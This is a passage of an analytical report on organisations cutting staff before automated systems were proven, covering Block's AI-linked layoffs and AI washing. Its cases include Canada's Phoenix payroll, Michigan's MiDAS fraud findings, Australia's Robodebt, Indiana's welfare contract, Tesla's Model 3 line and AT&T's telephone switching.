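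Block had more evidence than a supplier's demonstration. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that staff had used its in-house AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. She cited a 40% productivity gain per engineer since September, and a risk model that used to take a quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time. This is real experience with AI, but it concerns how fast engineers produce software and gives little evidence of how reliably a company with 40% fewer people handles fraud, compliance or unusual customer problems. Hoque and colleagues class the layoffs as anticipatory because Dorsey presented them as a bet on where the technology was heading.

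Ahuja answered sceptics by pointing to gross profit per employee, which rose from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But the company forecast gross profit growth of only 18% for 2026, which would raise the figure to about $1.18 million with an unchanged staff. Dividing the same profit among 6,000 people instead of 10,000 gives nearly $2 million. Most of the predicted doubling therefore comes from the dismissals, and would appear whatever the AI tools could do, as long as profits held up for the year.

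Block's gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22% higher than a year before, while spending on product development fell by 11%. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) concluded that AI and automation were filling the gap left by the departed staff. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew by 40%. That growth would have raised profits even without the layoffs.

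The results count against predictions that Block would collapse within months. They are weak evidence that AI replaced the work of 4,000 people, and bad lending decisions take time to show up. Loan losses are rising, though nothing links them to the job cuts.

### What an early cut offers a manager

A layoff brings certain, immediate savings, while its costs are uncertain and take longer to appear. When Block announced its cuts, it also raised its profit forecast for the year. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen, quoted in American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, expected higher financial projections in the near term, and only later questions about whether the smaller company could carry out its plans.

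Many firms also need the savings to pay for the AI. The research firm Gartner found that 54% of businesses with revenue of at least $250 million plan to fund AI by cutting costs and reducing administrative and sales staff (Woollacott, 2026, *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*). Only 4% fund it from savings produced by existing AI. This makes careful testing hard, because a firm that needs its handlers' wages to buy the system can't keep them on to check it. Governments can constrain themselves in the same way by promising savings, as Canada did with its Phoenix pay system.

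An earlier Gartner survey suggests that job cuts are a poor sign that automation is working. In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner (2026) questioned 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were testing or using AI agents and other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns from the technology were high or poor. If firms cut staff because the systems had taken over the work, cuts should be more common where returns are high. The results are self-reported and don't show that cutting staff lowers returns, but they suggest that many firms cut for reasons other than measured results.

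Companies may cut staff early to please investors. Block's shares rose by nearly 18% the day after it announced its layoffs, although it had also just reported strong earnings and raised its forecast, so the rise can't be attributed to the layoffs alone. Such a rise isn't typical. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years and found that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero (Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). Managers still expect such announcements to raise their company's value, according to Ma, and some firms cut staff before investing in AI to free up the money. The hope of a higher share price may be enough to motivate a cut, and one case as famous as Block's can sustain that hope.

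Fear of falling behind competitors can lead companies to cut staff even without a reward from the stock market. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies start cutting, competition may push others to follow. Adams (2026) reports in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that by August, Dorsey was telling investors that other businesses could copy Block's strategy. His forecast that most companies will make similar changes is about what employers will do, so it could come true through imitation alone, even if AI proved unreliable at the jobs being cut.

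There is little direct evidence of copying. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff, which found that information about AI's potential to raise productivity changes firms' beliefs and makes them more likely to adopt it. This is evidence that beliefs affect whether firms adopt AI, but not that they lead firms to dismiss people.

Sellers of AI benefit when customers believe that a system can replace staff, because they can then compare its price with a salary instead of with other software. Gartner expects spending on AI agent software to grow from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026. Block has become a seller since its layoffs. In November 2026 商傳媒 reported that it had launched Builderlab, a platform that offers its internal AI tools to other companies, and that Dorsey considered the opportunity much larger than Block. Block now has a commercial reason to describe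 its layoffs as a success, though the launch came months after them and may not have influenced the decision. Those who warn against cuts also have products to sell. Scaled Agile, which issued the Return on AI Institute's press release, sells a programme for training staff to use AI.

Finally, the people who decide on a cut bear little of the harm if it goes wrong. In the silent-repair example, customers bear the 800 wrong decisions per 10,000 claims. The evidence from real firms is mostly about staff. Ahuja, for example, acknowledged that Block's remaining employees would take on more work in the near term. These surveys didn't measure what customers lost. Some of the harm does return to the firm. Ma's team found that employees' comments about AI on the review site Glassdoor became sharply more negative after AI-related layoffs, and that firms whose employees dislike AI tend to be less productive.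 But that is a correlation, and a board would find it hard to trace such gradual harm to one decision.

### When AI is only the excuse

AI washing means presenting ordinary cuts as the result of AI. It can inflate counts of AI layoffs, because those counts rely on the reasons employers give. Employers attributed about 55,000 American layoffs to AI in 2025, according to figures from the firm Challenger in Fortune (2026). *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a tracker that has since been updated, counts more than 170,000 people affected in 2026 by layoffs for which companies named AI or automation as a cause.

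In Resume.org's survey, 59% of hiring managers also said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble (People Matters' *Six in 10 firms blame AI for layoffs, but survey shows otherwise*). Angelo cites a January 2026 report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs chief executives linked to AI really resulted from earlier overhiring. In a survey covered by Allwork.Space (2026), nearly a third of companies said AI had already reduced their headcount, but 59% of those cutting staff pointed to falling revenue.

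Companies seem to mention AI less where a false statement could get them into legal trouble. The software company Orgvue examined the annual reports that America's 500 largest companies file with regulators and found that AI contributed to fewer than 10% of restructurings (*Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI*, 2026). Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, and companies might leave AI out of their filings to avoid awkward questions, so the true share could be higher. But job losses are too widespread for AI to explain them all. S&P Global reports that 83% of the companies in its index of large global firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier.

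Block also had ordinary business reasons to cut staff. Dorsey conceded that it had hired too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that it had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of its staff were at risk in a broader overhaul. If Block would have cut 10% anyway, belief in AI could explain at most the remaining 30 or so percentage points. It may explain less, since Block could already have been preparing the larger cut.

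When a firm uses AI only as an excuse for layoffs, there is no self-fulfilling capability claim, because the firm would have made the same cuts anyway. But other firms may believe the excuse. A rival that copies the layoffs because it wrongly believes AI made them possible is acting on a capability claim, even though the first firm was not.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell belief from excuse:

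- Board papers from before the cut would show whether its size changed when the firm's view of AI changed.
- The choice of jobs matters. A firm acting on a belief about AI should cut the tasks it expects the system to do, while one that is short of money should also cut projects and offices that AI doesn't touch.
- Competitors with similar finances and a similar history of overhiring, but less faith in AI, give a rough idea of what would have happened anyway.
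- A firm that relied on AI has a reason to rehire when the system disappoints, as Ford did, whereas one that only wanted a smaller wage bill does not. A firm that doesn't rehire may simply find it too expensive, so this evidence is more useful in one direction than the other.

An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. Researchers could take a large group of managers, give a random half of them accurate information about how reliably current AI systems do a particular job, and compare the two halves' hiring and layoffs over the following year. If the informed managers kept more or fewer staff than the others, beliefs about AI would be driving at least some of the decisions.

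## What happened with Canada's Phoenix pay system?

Companies rarely publish the documents that would show why they cut staff, but Canada's federal payroll is an exception. In 2016 the government replaced its 40-year-old pay system with software called Phoenix, after eliminating about 1,200 positions for payroll specialists. Federal auditors later read the emails of ten senior executives and checked the staffing calculations. They were still reporting on the payroll in 2026.

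Phoenix was conventional software, not AI. IBM customised PeopleSoft, a commercial product, to apply the government's pay rules. The case still bears on AI because it began with job cuts made in anticipation of the new system. A belief about AI could lead to the same decision, and the loss of staff would do similar damage. Phoenix is an easier case than the insurer's because people notice when their pay is wrong.

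### One adviser, 400 files

In 2009 the government started two projects at once. The first moved pay work for 46 of the 101 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The second replaced the pay software in all 101. The government budgeted 310 million Canadian dollars for the two projects and expected them to save about $70 million a year from 2016.

Pay advisers enter changes such as promotions and parental leave, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that 550 positions at Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers, replaced the roughly 1,200 that the 46 departments gave up. This could work only if each adviser handled many more employees' files, and the auditors describe that productivity gain as the main source of the savings.

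| | Files per adviser | Files that 460 advisers could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Before centralisation | 184 | about 85,000 |
| Expected after centralisation | 200 | 92,000 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |
| Actual, July 2015 | about 150 | 69,000 |

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, moved 92,000 files to Miramichi, assuming that each adviser would manage 200. By July 2015 it knew that they managed about 150, fewer than before the move, because many experienced advisers had refused to relocate and their replacements lacked training. The centre therefore held 23,000 more files than it could handle. The executives running the project hired no extra advisers, kept the forecast of 400 files per adviser, and then gave Miramichi the other 92,000 files.

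At 150 files each, 184,000 files require about 1,230 advisers, close to the number of positions the government had eliminated. For 460 advisers to be enough, each would have had to handle more than two and a half times as many files with Phoenix, but the plan had assumed only a doubling. The auditors argue that the executives should first have checked whether advisers could handle 200 files each on the old system, and then reconsidered how much Phoenix could add.

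### How the layoffs fixed the launch date

In 2017 the government commissioned a study of the project from the consultancy Goss Gilroy Inc. *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* reports that more than 700 advisers received layoff notices in October 2014, sixteen months before the launch. The notices took effect on 1 April 2016. Many advisers found other jobs before then, so departments ran short of advisers and passed unfinished work to Miramichi.

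The notices also made delay difficult. Withdrawing or postponing them would have broken terms that the government had negotiated with its unions, and departments had no money to keep the advisers after March. An official told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2018) that the advisers' departure drove most of the timeline. In January 2016, the department told senior officials from across the government that one reason not to wait was a lack of pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had let the advisers go because it expected Phoenix to work, and their absence became a reason to launch Phoenix before anyone had shown that it worked.

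Delay was possible. The department had already postponed the launch once, from the autumn of 2015, and the layoffs with it. Goss Gilroy adds that the most senior officials could have sought an exception to the union terms, but the project's reports were so positive that this seemed unnecessary.

### The warnings

The first serious warning came in 2012, when IBM told the department that the software would cost $274 million, against an approved budget of $155 million. The department removed or deferred more than 100 functions, left others untested, and shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. It did not ask for more money or re-examine the forecast savings. One of the missing functions was processing retroactive pay, which mattered a great deal because more than half of the government's pay transactions concerned changes at least 60 days old, according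 to Goss Gilroy.

The auditors later sampled 111 of the 984 functions that advisers needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's tests, and the department never retested them. In June 2015, the executives cancelled a pilot in one department that would have shown how Phoenix performed in real use while the old system kept paying people. They cancelled it because the software had major defects and they had no time to reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch.

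The department's readiness dashboards for February 2016 nevertheless showed departments and agencies as ready. Officials could not explain to the auditors how they had calculated some of the measures. In the checklists used for the dashboards, departments themselves had warned that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none.

Two outside reviews reached opposite conclusions. The department hired S.i. Systems, which judged Phoenix ready, but the project's executives had approved the review's questionnaire and list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The Treasury Board Secretariat, acting for the government as employer, hired Gartner, which warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, and running the old and new systems side by side to compare their results. It delivered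 its report on 11 February 2016, and the executives launched Phoenix on 24 February without considering the findings.

Fourteen departments also raised significant concerns in January. The department in charge of Phoenix assured them that it had solved the problems or had procedures for solving them. It said that Phoenix still had more than 100 known defects but that there were manual solutions. Those solutions required pay advisers, and the same project was cutting the number of advisers. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and nobody had tested it. Under the plan, Phoenix would keep running in every scenario but one.

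The auditors called the Phoenix project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". At the 2018 hearing, an auditor said the three executives responsible had told them they believed the system was working as intended. The executives had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, they trusted the software and were not merely using it as an excuse for a cut.

### Half the paycheques wrong

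For a few weeks, ministers thought the launch had gone well. In March 2016, the minister responsible, Judy Foote, said that Phoenix had "proven to be a success". The House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2016) records an opposition member reading the remark back to her that September. Another member recalled that Foote had reported only 77 unresolved cases at an earlier hearing. By July, the government was acknowledging about 80,000.

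The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found errors in about 30% of employees' paycheques in April 2016 and in 51% a year later. Both figures date from after the first departments switched to Phoenix, so they show errors becoming more common under Phoenix but do not measure the change from the old system. Outstanding pay requests at Miramichi rose from 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. By then the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228 million, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed the government $295 million.

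The department took four months to recognise that the problem was serious. It did not track pay errors, and told the auditors that it could not be expected to because the causes were too varied. At first it mostly blamed departmental staff, who often did enter information late or incorrectly, but the software was also at fault. After the launch the department discovered that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days.

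### Why the government could not go back

Foote told the committee in 2016 that she had asked whether the government could return to the old system. Officials said no, because 700 advisers had gone and other systems had changed. She also asked about running both systems, and they said that would not work either. The advisers had moved into other jobs, "so you couldn't bring them back", she said, according to openparliament.ca. The old system relied heavily on manual work, so its software would have been of little use without the advisers.

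The government instead had to rebuild its pay staff while running Phoenix. By mid-2017 it had hired, reassigned or planned to hire nearly 1,400 people to deal with the pay problems, more than the 1,200 positions it had eliminated. A year later it had more than 1,600 pay staff, up from 550 at the launch. Officials told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that they were training new advisers because they could find no experienced ones to hire. Goss Gilroy's interviewees said a newcomer can need several years to master federal pay, which has more than 80,000 rules.

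Cost estimates have risen repeatedly. In 2017 departments expected to spend $540 million over three years. The Standing Senate Committee on National Finance later put unplanned spending at about $2.2 billion. In June 2025 Alex Benay, a senior official at the department, estimated that taxpayers had spent about $5.1 billion (The Canadian Press, 2025). The promised savings of $70 million a year would take about 73 years to cover that sum.

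### The payroll ten years later

The backlog had fallen to 233,653 overdue transactions by the end of September 2025, from a recent peak of 447,080, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). The remaining backlog affected 133,619 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions in it were more than a year old.

The same audit reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay or acting pay (earned while temporarily doing a more senior job) during 2024–25. A briefing for members of parliament, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), puts pay accuracy at 98.4%. Both figures may be right, because a small error rate per paycheque adds up over a year. The briefing does not specify whether 98.4% is the chance that a single paycheque is correct. If it is, and errors occur independently,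 someone who receives 26 paycheques a year has a 34% chance of at least one error.

The department's measure of speed is more misleading. It counts only the time advisers spend on a transaction, not the time they spend checking the work or waiting for documents from another department. The auditors say this "stop-the-clock" method makes processing look faster than it is and can hide the causes of delay.

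People still do much of the work that Phoenix was supposed to take over. According to Policy Options (2024), Phoenix issued 13.1 million payments in one recent year, and advisers had to complete 1.6 million of them manually. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, staff at the pay centre processed 79,000 transactions by hand, while automation handled 25,000. The department now says AI will play a key role in processing these cases.

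In 2025 the government chose Dayforce, a commercial personnel and pay system, to replace Phoenix. The preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the move. Senior officials rejected another "big bang" switch, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). Three organisations are due to move first, in 2027–28, and Phoenix will keep running until everyone has moved. Officials will learn less from this than from true parallel running unless they also compare what both systems would pay the same employees.

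In January 2026 the department brought the completion date forward by three years, to March 2031, partly to limit how long it must run two systems, which is expensive. The auditors concluded that the government was managing the project properly overall. But they warned that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog, and that errors left in the backlog could carry over into the new system.

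### How well does Phoenix fit the pattern?

Phoenix is a clear case of premature deployment, but it is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's strict sense, because the capability claim never came true. Work planned for 550 people needed more than 1,600. The claim did not seem true for long either, since employees, unions and auditors publicly refuted it. Even so, the government has depended for a decade on a system it knew was bad. Unlike the insurer's board, which had no signal that anything was wrong, the government had hundreds of thousands of signals, but it had lost the people who could take over in time when the system failed.

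The failure had other causes besides faith in the software. The move to Miramichi had already driven away experienced advisers, and the centre's outstanding requests rose from about 41,800 to 95,600 during 2015, before Phoenix had paid anyone. Part of that rise came from more departments sending their files. Still, the government might have had a payroll crisis even if it had kept the old software. Public Services and Procurement Canada now attributes the failure to underestimating the difficulty of replacing the software and moving the work to Miramichi at the same time.

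The government made the cuts, however, mostly because of what it expected the software to do. Goss Gilroy breaks down an expected saving of $78.1 million a year, slightly more than the auditors' figure. Centralisation accounted for only $10.8 million. The rest was to come from linking pay to personnel records, letting employees and managers enter their own information, and automating calculations. Goss Gilroy concluded that there had been overconfidence in the software, and heard that some executives had dismissed concerns by saying the project was just replacing "a giant calculator". Relocation caused much of the early damage, but the government would have had little reason to think that 460 advisers could do the work if it had not believed in Phoenix.

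Keeping everything as it was would also have been risky, because the old system was failing and advisers were leaving at an above-average rate. The fair comparison is with a slower replacement that kept the advisers until the software was shown to work.

The 55 departments outside the pay centre come closest to providing that comparison. They adopted Phoenix but kept about 800 advisers of their own. Marie Lemay, the department's most senior official, told the 2018 hearing that departments which had kept their advisers were doing much better, with about 20% of the queue more than 30 days old, compared with 70% elsewhere. By then the difference in staffing levels had largely gone. The 55 departments had fewer than 140 employees per adviser, and the expanded pay centre had about 115 per member of its pay staff. This suggests that lost experience and the inherited backlog mattered more than the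 number of staff. But Lemay's figures were spoken and approximate, and the government had not chosen at random which departments kept their advisers. Even with their own advisers, both of the departments in this group that the auditors examined in 2017 had significant difficulty supplying accurate pay information on time.

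## What do other automation cases show?

Phoenix is only one case, so this section covers five others: three benefit agencies, a car factory and the American telephone network. For each, it describes what people claimed about the system, which staff the organisation gave up and whether it had tested the system by then, what warnings it received, and how things ended. None of these systems used modern AI. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described Michigan's system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

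### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2010 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpaid benefits, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency ordered a $47 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to save labour and catch fraud. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a state report said MiDAS would run "efficiently and without human intervention".

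MiDAS went live in October 2013. For the next 22 months the agency could find someone guilty of fraud and take their wages without any employee opening the file:

1. The software compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If no reply arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even from claimants who said they had not meant to give false information.
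3. It sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
4. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency seized tax refunds and then wages.

The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Many notices also went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

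Bridge Magazine reports that the agency laid off 400 full- and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, about a year before MiDAS was installed. The agency could not yet have seen the system handle real claims. It is less certain that it made the cuts because it expected MiDAS to replace those employees, since unemployment had been falling and an agency needs fewer staff when it has fewer claims.

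The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that examiners review each decision the software proposed. But CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. That hesitation may have let some fraud through, but it probably also protected many people who had made honest mistakes.

Early results could easily be mistaken for success. Fraud findings rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, according to figures in Bridge Magazine. State officials said the system was saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. A summary of the supplier's own case study, Fast Enterprises' *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, lists among the benefits a 105% rise in one broad class of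 decisions, achieved with a smaller workforce. The rise in fraud findings would seem to confirm a belief that the old staff had missed a lot of fraud, but false accusations also raise the count.

On 29 April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some records from the old computer had not transferred properly, and MiDAS could not read certain scanned letters and faxes, so the agency was accusing people of hiding information they had already sent. CSG mentioned trouble with the transferred records in May 2014, but the automatic findings continued for another 15 months.

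Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy group, testified that his recommendations against the fraud rules went "unheeded", according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". She switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

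### What the 93% measures

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone. Reviewers overturned 20,965 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the state's final review, which covered nearly three times as many cases.

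| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, computer then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93% rate is right for the first batch but too high for the fraud findings as a whole. None of these rates measures how well MiDAS handled ordinary claims or how much real fraud it missed.

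The state says that in most reversed cases people had still received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. Other cases were errors of arithmetic. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part, and 72% of those rested on averaged wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency had spread the total an employer paid a claimant in a three-month quarter evenly over the weeks. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 before his layoff in February 2014 and nothing for the rest of the quarter, according to a lawsuit that Bridge Magazine describes. Spread over 13 weeks, that becomes about $724 a week, including weeks when he had no work.

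Counts of the people wrongly accused also differ. The Associated Press reported at least 20,000 in January 2017, when the state had published only its first review. Carr gives about 40,000, but in May 2017 the agency used that figure for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it upheld. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals, but that is a count of cases, and some people had several. The state counted 49,910 people and about 67,700 cases, including appeals. At that ratio, 44,000 reversals suggest more than 30,000 people.

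In 2015 the agency still had enough staff to resume making fraud decisions, but correcting the earlier ones took far longer. In January 2017 a federal judge halted collections until staff had reviewed each case, and the governor signed a law requiring human verification. Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) requires an employee or agent to "examine the facts and independently determine" that a violation was intentional. The state refunded $20.8 million. Michigan's Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that the accused could seek damages, in a four-to-three decision, according to Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The agency kept MiDAS for its other work and signed a contract for a replacement in 2023, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New modern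 computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023).

### Robodebt

Australia used averages in much the same way, on a larger scale. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the scheme in its July 2023 report. In 2015 the government announced that comparing welfare records with tax records would recover overpaid benefits and save more than a billion Australian dollars. Until then, compliance officers had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016 an automated system sent as many as 20,000 letters a week.

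The department lost its human checks without a mass dismissal, by taking officers out of individual decisions and giving their work to the people under suspicion. Those people had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. If they could not find them, or never saw the letter, the system divided their annual income into equal fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of those 13 fortnights. It bills her $5,850, although she owes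 nothing.

Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it is wrong for most people who move in and out of work, and they are the most likely to claim benefits.

Lawyers in the government's social services department had advised in late 2014 that using averages this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the legal problem. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not stop the practice or appeal the rulings. An appeal might have produced a binding public judgment. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

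The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case. The court later put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A conventional software test would not have exposed this error, because the program did the division correctly. Moffett-Massey's remark about MiDAS also applies here. A system can do exactly what its owners specified and still be unreliable at its job, which in both countries was to establish what a person owed.

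### Indiana and IBM

Indiana handed its welfare administration to a group of companies led by IBM in December 2006, under a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion. The state claimed this would cut costs and fraud and make applying easier. About 1,500 state workers moved to the contractors. Families had previously dealt with a caseworker in a county office who knew their file. Under the new system, they applied online or by telephone, sent documents to a central office, and spoke to whoever answered at a call centre. Software assigned each task to the next available worker, so nobody was responsible for a whole case.

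Indiana introduced the system in stages, starting with 12 counties in October 2007 and reaching 59 of 92 by the following spring. Applicants reported long waits and lost documents, and the state refused many of them benefits for "failure to cooperate" because a form had gone missing. These refusals reduce spending, so they can look like savings in a budget report.

The 33 counties that kept the old system provide an unusually good comparison. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer (2023) used the staged introduction of the new system to estimate its effects. A year after a county switched, enrolment had fallen by about 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. The switch combined automation, call centres and a private contractor, so these estimates can't isolate the effect of the software.

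Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the contract, cancelled it in October 2009. Indiana kept the online and telephone applications but brought back local caseworkers. This was easier because many of the caseworkers were still employed by a contractor that the state retained, and a third of the counties had never stopped working the old way. The lawsuits between Indiana and IBM lasted another decade, and the courts awarded the state $78 million in damages.

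### Tesla's Model 3 line

Elon Musk expected robots to let Tesla build its Model 3 car faster and more cheaply than other manufacturers could. The company planned 100,000 cars in 2017 and 400,000 in 2018, according to Palladium's *The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a 2019 opinion essay. It built only about 2,400 in the last three months of 2017 and did not deliver its 100,000th Model 3 until October 2018.

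Everyone at Tesla could see how many cars the line produced each day. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed conveyor systems, gave work back to people, and at the end of June reached its target of 5,000 cars in a week, six months late. Battery production had also held the company back. Tesla had less to rebuild than the benefit agencies did, because it had not dismissed a trained Model 3 workforce and experienced workers were assembling its other models in the same factory.

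Tesla lost money on every car it failed to build, but when a benefit agency wrongly accused someone, that person lost money and had to prove the mistake. In Michigan this could mean asking the agency to reconsider, then going before a judge, returning to the same judge for a rehearing, and appealing to a commission and finally a state court, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. Only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 cases were resolved on appeal, and an agency could mistake that low number for evidence that its findings were accurate.

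| System | Who first met the errors | Who had to get them corrected | From launch to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Model 3 line | Tesla | Tesla | Under a year |
| MiDAS | Claimants | Claimants | 22 months |
| Indiana's welfare system | Applicants | Applicants | 2 years |
| Robodebt | Recipients | Recipients | Over 3 years |

### Telephone switching

Mechanical switching replaced most of a large workforce of telephone operators, and the service kept working. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and a small exchange in Indiana began using one the next year. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, still connected calls by hand, and operators made up more than half of its staff. It began converting exchanges in 1919, had mechanised over half of its network by 1940, and closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

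The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the automation of telephone switching in two papers, *Answering the Call of Automation* and *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*. The claim that an automatic switch would connect callers to the number they dialled was modest and easy to check. Callers knew at once if they had reached a stranger, and the company could count failed calls and time the successful ones. Smaller telephone companies had used automatic switches for more than two decades by the time AT&T converted its first exchange.

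AT&T usually converted an exchange overnight, so it did not run the old and new methods side by side on the same lines for long. The rest of the network was its safeguard, because manual exchanges kept working in other parts of the same city and operators in converted areas still handled long-distance calls and requests for help. The company kept people with the necessary skills for decades after it first had evidence that the machines worked.

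But AT&T was slow to replace its operators for practical and financial reasons, not out of caution. Feigenbaum and Gross found that operators did much more than plug in cables, so the company had to adapt its billing, equipment and telephone numbers before it could do without operators. Mechanical switching was also cost-effective only in large markets at first. AT&T may well have waited longer than it needed to.

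Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market later were about as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and service work grew. But women who were operators when their exchange converted were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have left paid work.

### The selection problem

These cases are a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into software that works. A collection of famous failures therefore can't show how often automation fails, and it is a poor guide to why. Suppose that 80% of organisations cut staff before testing their software, and that this makes no difference to the outcome. About 80% of the failures will still involve early cuts, and someone who reads only about failures may conclude that the cuts caused them. Testing that conclusion requires knowing how many of the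 successful organisations also cut staff early.

The well-known cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed. MiDAS became famous because claimants found lawyers and a newspaper obtained the agency's records. A system that slightly underpaid everyone might never attract lawyers or reporters. There is no obvious way to tell whether the well-known cases leave out more successes or more failures.

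The Palladium essay shows how this can mislead. It uses Tesla, Boeing's 737 Max and General Motors' robots of the 1980s to argue that deep learning would probably never completely replace people at complex tasks. That forecast looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2019. The essay's example of automation done well is the cash machine, which it says left banks employing more tellers than before. The number of American tellers has since dropped sharply, so the same case can support different conclusions at different times.

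### Which differences hold up?

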